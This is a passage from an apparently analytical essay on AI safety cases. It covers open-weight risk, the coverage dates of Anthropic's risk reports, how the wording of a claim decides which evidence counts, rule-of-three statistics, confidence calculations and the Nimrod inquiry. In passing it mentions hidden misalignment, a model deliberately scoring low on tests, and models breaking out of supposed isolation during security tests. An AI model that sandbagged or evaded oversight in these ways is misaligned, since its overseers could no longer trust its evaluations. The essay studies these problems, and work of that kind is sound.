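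This could greatly shorten the five days for revision in the expanded template. It would help less with detection, because there is no indicator for an attack that nobody has imagined. Being able to update the safety case quickly could also tempt developers to repair the argument instead of the system. If the score reaches 45%, the developer could raise the maximum to 50% and carry on, so somebody outside the team should approve any change to a limit.

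### Weights that nobody can recall

These limits all assume the developer can act when the claim ends. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies, and it may never learn that somebody has trained one far beyond the 10% allowance. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a safety case for an open model to need more foresight.

If no response can withdraw the model, *L* in the response-time condition has no end, so the present risk plus the worst rise at any future time must stay within T. In the earlier example, the risk passes T after two months and the developer cannot withdraw the model. The developer of an open model therefore needs a reason to believe that the risk will level off below T.

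The developer could still try to reduce the damage by making society more robust. For example, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues mention using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Such measures count as a response in the calculation if they lower the chance of a successful attack or the damage it would do. But they depend on many other organisations acting in time, and the developer can promise much less about whether a water company updates its software than about its own servers.

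### Coverage dates and unreleased models

Anthropic's risk reports limit their claims to the period up to a coverage date, which falls before publication. Anthropic published the August 2026 report on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July, so it does not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after that date. Mowshowitz comments that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

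On a general index of capability, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the report's other main subject. Mowshowitz equates this lead with only about a month of progress, but on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A report published about a month after the period it covers could therefore miss a gain of this size.

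The gap grows until the next report appears. In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic said it expected to publish one every three to six months. If reports come six months apart and each describes the situation a month before publication, the latest assessment could be seven months out of date just before the next one appears.

A coverage date fixes which systems and safeguards the claim is about, but people can learn more about them afterwards. On 23 July, eight days after the coverage date, Anthropic began the review that uncovered the April incident, which had happened well inside the covered period. Anthropic was right to let the disclosures affect the August rating, because a report that used only what the company knew on 15 July would have been misleading on the day it came out. A clear claim would give one date for the state of the systems and another for the evidence.

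Including Model 2 avoids a different gap. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to release, yet staff use it heavily for coding and other work. If the company assessed models only at release, it would never have to assess this one.

When Anthropic releases a model between reports that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Claude Mythos Preview met that description, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) appeared on 7 April. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was too late, because launch partners seem to have had access to the model well before then.

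Whether the company broke its rule depends on whether giving a few partners access counts as a release. It probably should count under the rule, because partners can be harmed by a model or misuse it as soon as they have it. A trigger tied to internal deployment would be safer still, because Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic before any partner received it, and the risk of sabotage inside the company began then.

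Outside review adds another delay. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. Mythos Preview had been out for a month by then, but the most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers could keep up better if developers sent them the argument before the deployment decision and only the changes afterwards.

Carrying an old assessment forward is quicker, but it needs a separate argument that the assessment still applies. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic again rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to the August report for its reasons. The August report argued in part that the particular training processes behind the models it covered were unlikely to have produced hidden misalignment. That argument can support a claim about Fable 5.1 only if Fable 5.1 was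 trained in a similar enough way, or if Anthropic has examined the differences.

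## How the wording of the claim decides what counts as evidence

Records of how a developer trained a model can help show that the model has no hidden aims, but they are nearly useless for showing that it could not help someone make a weapon.

### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument is short:

1. Evidence counts only if it bears on the claim.
2. The claim fixes the harm, the strength (anything from "cannot" to "probably won't", or a number), the context and the period.
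3. Therefore, changing any of these changes which evidence is relevant and how much of it is enough.

It is hard to deny that evidence has to bear on the claim, but evidence can bear on a claim and still add very little. Barrett and colleagues describe several ways to weigh evidence, and one simply compares the probability of the claim C before and after seeing the evidence E:

P(C | E) − P(C)

If a reviewer was 90% sure before a test that a small model couldn't write a working cyberattack, and is 91% sure afterwards, the reviewer's confidence is high, but the test added only one percentage point to it.

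Relevance also depends on what else the reviewer believes, so a developer can make almost any fact relevant by adding a side-claim. For example, a company's good record of protecting credit card numbers is relevant to the security of its model weights if the same team protects both. The first premise still holds, but the developer now needs evidence for the side-claim too.

The second premise is true only of well-written claims. The claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" doesn't specify a time period or an amount of harm. Barrett and colleagues think an executive relying on it would need definitions of "system" and "unacceptable risk", and that the second might be defined as a probability of losing more than a stated amount of money or number of lives. Without definitions, readers supply their own, and two readers may reasonably demand different evidence for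 the same claim.

A developer that switches to a weaker claim needs no new tests. If some evidence makes it 99% likely that a risk is below 1 in a million, it also makes it at least 99% likely that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. Switching to a stronger claim usually does require new evidence, and so does switching to a claim about something else, for example from "this model cannot design a weapon" to "this model does not lie".

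### One model, four claims

Clymer and colleagues compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail or simply doesn't steal. A birth certificate would be excellent evidence that the robber is an infant, but it wouldn't help show that a jail is secure.

Now imagine a company that has offered a general-purpose assistant to the public for a year and wants to continue. It has four pieces of evidence:

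- With its safeguards off, the assistant failed 96 of 100 tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon.
- With the safeguards on, a red team needed 60 hours on average to get a full answer to a harmful request.
- In 3,000 simulated office jobs where the assistant could have got ahead by doing harm, it never did.
- During the year, nobody traced a disaster to the assistant.

The table shows roughly how much each result supports four possible top-level claims.

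| Claim | Failed capability test | Red-team result | Alignment test | Clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Strong support, if the testers drew out its full ability | Almost none | Indirect | Almost none |
| With its safeguards, it adds little risk of such an attack | Some, for attacks by novices | The main evidence | Little | Very little |
| It will not act harmfully unprompted | Almost none | Little | The main evidence, within limits | Some, if staff check the logs |
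| Its total risk of killing 1,000 people is below 10⁻⁷ a year | Makes one route less likely | One input among many | One input among many | Next to none |

**It cannot help a novice.** This claim is about the assistant without its safeguards, so the capability test is the right kind of evidence. Clymer and colleagues would also want the company to train the assistant on worked examples of the tasks and test it again. They consider failure after this training stronger evidence of inability than failure after reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen approaches the model happens to try. Neither test shows how much the assistant could help a trained biologist.

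A correct and complete answer during red-teaming would count against the claim, but 60 hours of refusals do not support it, because a model can refuse questions it could answer. The alignment test gives some reason to think that the assistant didn't score low on purpose. The year without incidents is almost irrelevant, since perhaps no novice tried, and any who did had to get past safeguards that are not part of the claim.

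**With its safeguards, it adds little risk.** The 60 hours support this claim because they help the company estimate how many attackers would give up. The capability test also helps, since a jailbreak does less damage if the assistant can't help novices even without safeguards, but the test leaves out experts. The alignment test adds little, because an assistant that never does harm on its own may still do harm when a clever user asks it to.

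A year without a catastrophe gives the company little evidence about whether its safeguards work. In the earlier uplift example, the expected number of catastrophes per decade was 0.10 with no assistant, 0.13 with a safeguarded one and 0.40 with an unguarded one. If catastrophes happen at random at those rates, the chance of a year without any is 99.0%, 98.7% and 96.1% respectively. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the safeguards worked perfectly well or not at all would, after such a year, think it about 51% likely that they worked.

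**It will not act harmfully unprompted.** The alignment test is the main evidence, and a standard calculation shows how far it goes. If the assistant misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

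(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when n is large

By the statistical rule of three, the rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 clean tests. If the assistant has 1,000 similar opportunities to misbehave each day in real use, that rate would allow one harmful act a day, which is too many to support a claim that it "will not" misbehave.

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the tests. Clymer and colleagues warn of "black swans", inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically and may be too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur in deployment.

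The low score on weapons tasks hardly matters for this claim, because an assistant that knows no biology could still delete a hospital's records. The answers the red team obtained don't count against the claim, because the red team prompted them. The word "unprompted" is convenient for a developer because it narrows what counts as a violation. For example, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, but the testers had told them to attack something, so the claim could arguably still hold.

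The clean year is stronger evidence for this claim than for any other in the table, because small misdeeds would be frequent enough to count. But somebody has to read the logs, since otherwise a clean record means only that nobody noticed any misdeeds.

**Its total risk is below 10⁻⁷ a year.** This claim, the objective in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, covers every user and every route to harm. The capability test, the red-team result and the alignment test each bear on a few of those routes, so the company would need an argument to combine them and cover the rest, including theft of the model.

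### Thirty million years without a disaster

To rely on its safety record instead of that argument, the company would need about 30 million system-years without a disaster (3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, by the rule of three). A single year without a disaster rules out only a yearly probability above 95%.

Counting user-years instead of calendar years doesn't help. With 10 million users, the company collects 10 million user-years every year, but a limit of 10⁻⁷ for the whole service becomes 10⁻¹⁴ per user. The company would need 300 trillion user-years without an incident, which would again take 30 million years. The users also share one model, so a single new jailbreak could affect all of them at once.

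People do rely on accident-free records as evidence of safety. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry's finding that people involved in the aircraft's safety case widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even 30 perfect years, treated as 30 independent trials, would be compatible with a yearly chance of disaster of almost 10%.

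The years also differed from one another. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists what had changed by the time of the accident, including an ageing airframe and much heavier use in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. An AI system's past year may be an even worse guide to its next one, because attackers and the software around the model change quickly.

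A developer needs far fewer observations if it breaks the disaster into steps. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year, and it succeeds only if the attacker gets past the safeguards (at most a 1 in 100 chance), the assistant's help is then good enough (1 in 100), and the attacker then carries out the attack (1 in 1,000). The product is 10⁻⁷. Under the rule of three, supporting these figures takes 300, 300 and 3,000 trials without a success, or 3,600 in all.

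This greatly reduces the testing needed, but the developer now depends on the argument that joins the steps. That argument must cover every route, and each probability must apply to attackers who have already completed the earlier steps. Nobody can stage 3,000 real attacks, so the last figure would rest on stand-in tasks and expert judgement. If each of the three limits independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is only about 86%.

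### Matching claims with arguments and evidence

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to work out in general which arguments and evidence suit which claims. Their taxonomy is a set of overlapping labels, so one claim can belong to several types. The main pairings are roughly these:

| Claim | Example | Argument | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
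| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as the version it replaces | Comparison with a baseline | Benchmarks, controlled comparisons, expert review |
| Constrained | It is safe with text from internal sources, used by authorised staff | The controls together keep it within those limits | Checks that the controls enforce the limits |
| Capability-limited | It cannot connect to the internet | A technical barrier or a lack of ability prevents the harm | Inspection of the mechanism, red-team tests |
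| Threshold | Its estimated risk is below an agreed limit | Statistical estimate of the remaining risk | Risk models, test results, sensitivity analysis |

They also describe an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, but treat it as a placeholder for more specific claims.

The taxonomy also covers the reasoning each argument uses. A comparison generalises from a sample, so more test cases make it stronger. An argument from isolation is deductive. If a system has no network access, it can't send data out over the network. To support this argument, the developer needs to check that the system has no network access, rather than run more test cases. That premise turned out to be false in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

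One of their pairings is a mistake, I think, of exactly the kind a taxonomy should prevent.

In their example of an "intrinsic" argument, the claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and the support offered is that the system has been trained to refuse. Refusals in tests are evidence about the system as it stands, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The evidence therefore supports a claim about safeguards, but not the claim that the system is unable to cause serious harm.

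Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI. The typical safety case makes a conditional claim and supports it with test results. They found three recurring weaknesses:

- Authors often claim that a system is "no worse than" a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is or how large a difference would matter.
- Many don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence has to be.
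- At most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release.

Their own case study shows how hard it is to avoid the first weakness. In it, the AI tool replaces one of the two human reviewers who evaluate government tenders. The claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the main evidence is how consistently the two reviewers judge it. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% for a human with the AI tool and 3.0% for two humans.

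A difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200, and chance alone could easily move either rate by two points. Lee and colleagues also argue that the inconsistency is below a limit of 5%. But a process with a rate of 4.9% would also pass, despite being noticeably worse than two humans. The limit therefore supports a weaker claim than theirs, that the process is tolerable. Consistency also can't establish fairness, because two reviewers who both underrate small firms will agree with each other. Given the wording of the claim, Lee and colleagues were right to measure fairness separately.

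### How confident to be in a claim

Barrett and colleagues separate the probability inside a claim from the confidence that the claim is true. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts a sunny day, and 95% of the forecaster's past predictions were right. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is not part of the forecast. Similarly, a developer could be 95% confident in the claim that the yearly risk from its system is below 10⁻⁷.

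For a limit that strict, the remaining 5% matters more than the limit. Suppose the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument turned out to be wrong. The overall risk is then about

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

or 500 times the limit. To keep the contribution from a faulty argument down to 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to be 99.99% sure of its reasoning.

To assess confidence, Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method. The developer first makes the argument logically sound, then searches for defeaters, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. It attaches probabilities to the pieces of the argument and combines them only after checking the logic. It can multiply the probabilities, which assumes that the pieces are independent, or add up the doubts, which gives a cautious lower limit on confidence.

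One worked example uses the claim that a developer would detect a new type of cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. This claim is a small part of the cyber template and has seven elements, each given an invented probability between 60% and 90%. Multiplying the probabilities gave a confidence of about 17%. Adding up the doubts about each element gave 150%, so the lower limit on confidence was zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of each element, and a full safety case has many more than seven elements.

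Several things made the numbers hard to trust:

- Experts often have to guess the starting probabilities, because no data exist or the data may not apply to the future.
- The elements are not really independent. The same staff and budget may support both detection and shutdown.
- Each extra step lowers the result, so a careful argument with 20 explicit steps can score worse than a vague one with five.
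- The method requires a risk assessment for any doubt that remains, but nobody can properly assess the risk from a type of attack that nobody has thought of.

Practitioners seem to share these worries. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of such calculations and only one had a positive opinion. A single figure also leaves out the reasons behind it, which matter when reviewers reach the same conclusion for different reasons, as METR and Anthropic did.

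Barrett and colleagues conclude, like Bloomfield and Rushby, that confidence figures are best used for comparisons. In their example, resolving the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about whether managers would obey the shutdown protocol would raise it only to 20%. This comparison helps a team decide what to work on next, even if none of the three figures is right.

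They also suggest that a developer might earn more confidence by making a weaker claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is very hard to support, while "The probability of more than $10 billion in damage is at most 1%" is easier and requires the developer to build the probability into the argument.

### Claims fitted to the evidence

If weaker claims warrant more confidence, a developer can keep weakening its claim until the evidence is good enough. Suppose the company in the earlier example learns that its assistant can help novices after all. It could instead claim that the assistant gives no "significant" help, then no significant help with *new* pathogens, then none beyond what rival products offer. Each claim might be true even though the assistant is as dangerous as before.

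Choosing the claim after seeing the results also makes its reported confidence level misleading. If the company tests 20 false claims, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only the successful claim and its "95% confidence" can't tell that the company tested the others.

Concern about confirmation bias in safety cases is older than frontier AI. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, so its author knows the conclusion from the start. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identified. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, but they consider this one credible.

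The Nimrod is the standard example. Its original manufacturers took four years to write the safety case, and the engineers and crews at the aircraft's home base had no part in it. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that it left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. He also found that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling, because they were written to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what could make it unsafe.

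In the Nimrod safety case, the claim "it is safe" came first and the evidence was fitted to it, while an AI developer might start with the evidence and fit the claim to that. Both are possible when the same organisation controls the claim and the evidence. Haddon-Cave also cites an example from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that is close to the AI problem, the claim that "all identified hazards" have acceptable mitigations. That claim is easier to support if the developer identifies fewer hazards.

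One reply is that a regulator should set the limit before the tests so the developer can't soften it, though governments have mostly not set any. Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to turn parts of safety cases into hard standards where possible, like the aviation rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles with a specified reliability. This leaves less room for rewording, but the developer may still choose the context, the period and the assumptions, and even a strict limit provides little assurance if the claim excludes the dangerous uses.

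Reviewers therefore need to assess the objective as well as the argument, as Buhl and colleagues propose. Barrett and colleagues, adapting an idea from Bloomfield and Rushby, suggest that the reviewer sign a statement that covers, among other things, what evidence could disprove the claim. If the reviewer can't think of any, the claim is probably too vague to be useful.

Weakening a claim can be legitimate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should weaken some claims, which it calls "right-scaling". It distinguishes descriptive claims, such as a model's score on a test of general knowledge, from normative claims that a model is safe enough. Normative claims have greater consequences, yet developers usually disclose less of the evidence for them. For example, developers may announce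 that outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons "above threshold", but they almost never publish the testing protocol or the reason for the threshold.

Under their proposal for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, authors would list every safety claim, its scope and the material needed to check it. If even confidential reviewers can't see that material, the claim could stay in the paper as context, but the authors couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. The same rule seems right for soft claims in safety cases. A developer may say only "we found no significant help with new pathogens" if it also gives up any decision that depended on the stronger claim.

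The remaining reply is to have someone else write a different claim. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the regulator and the armed services write them, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The British Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the name "safety case" but has a chapter on the pitfalls he described. Clymer and colleagues instead want outside experts to write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case.

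A separate risk case suits this problem well because its writers don't have to accept the developer's wording. If the developer claims only that novices get no help, the risk case can cover experts. Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar contest between those who write a safety case and those who challenge it, and compare it to a trial, in which the biases of defence and prosecution largely cancel out. They cite Leveson's report of a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. One person involved partly credited this to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

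The biases can cancel out only if the two sides are evenly matched. A developer has the model, the test data and perhaps a year to prepare, so a few outsiders with a summary and two weeks could not produce an equally strong case. Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into risk cases as into safety cases, and suggest that regulators pay for it.
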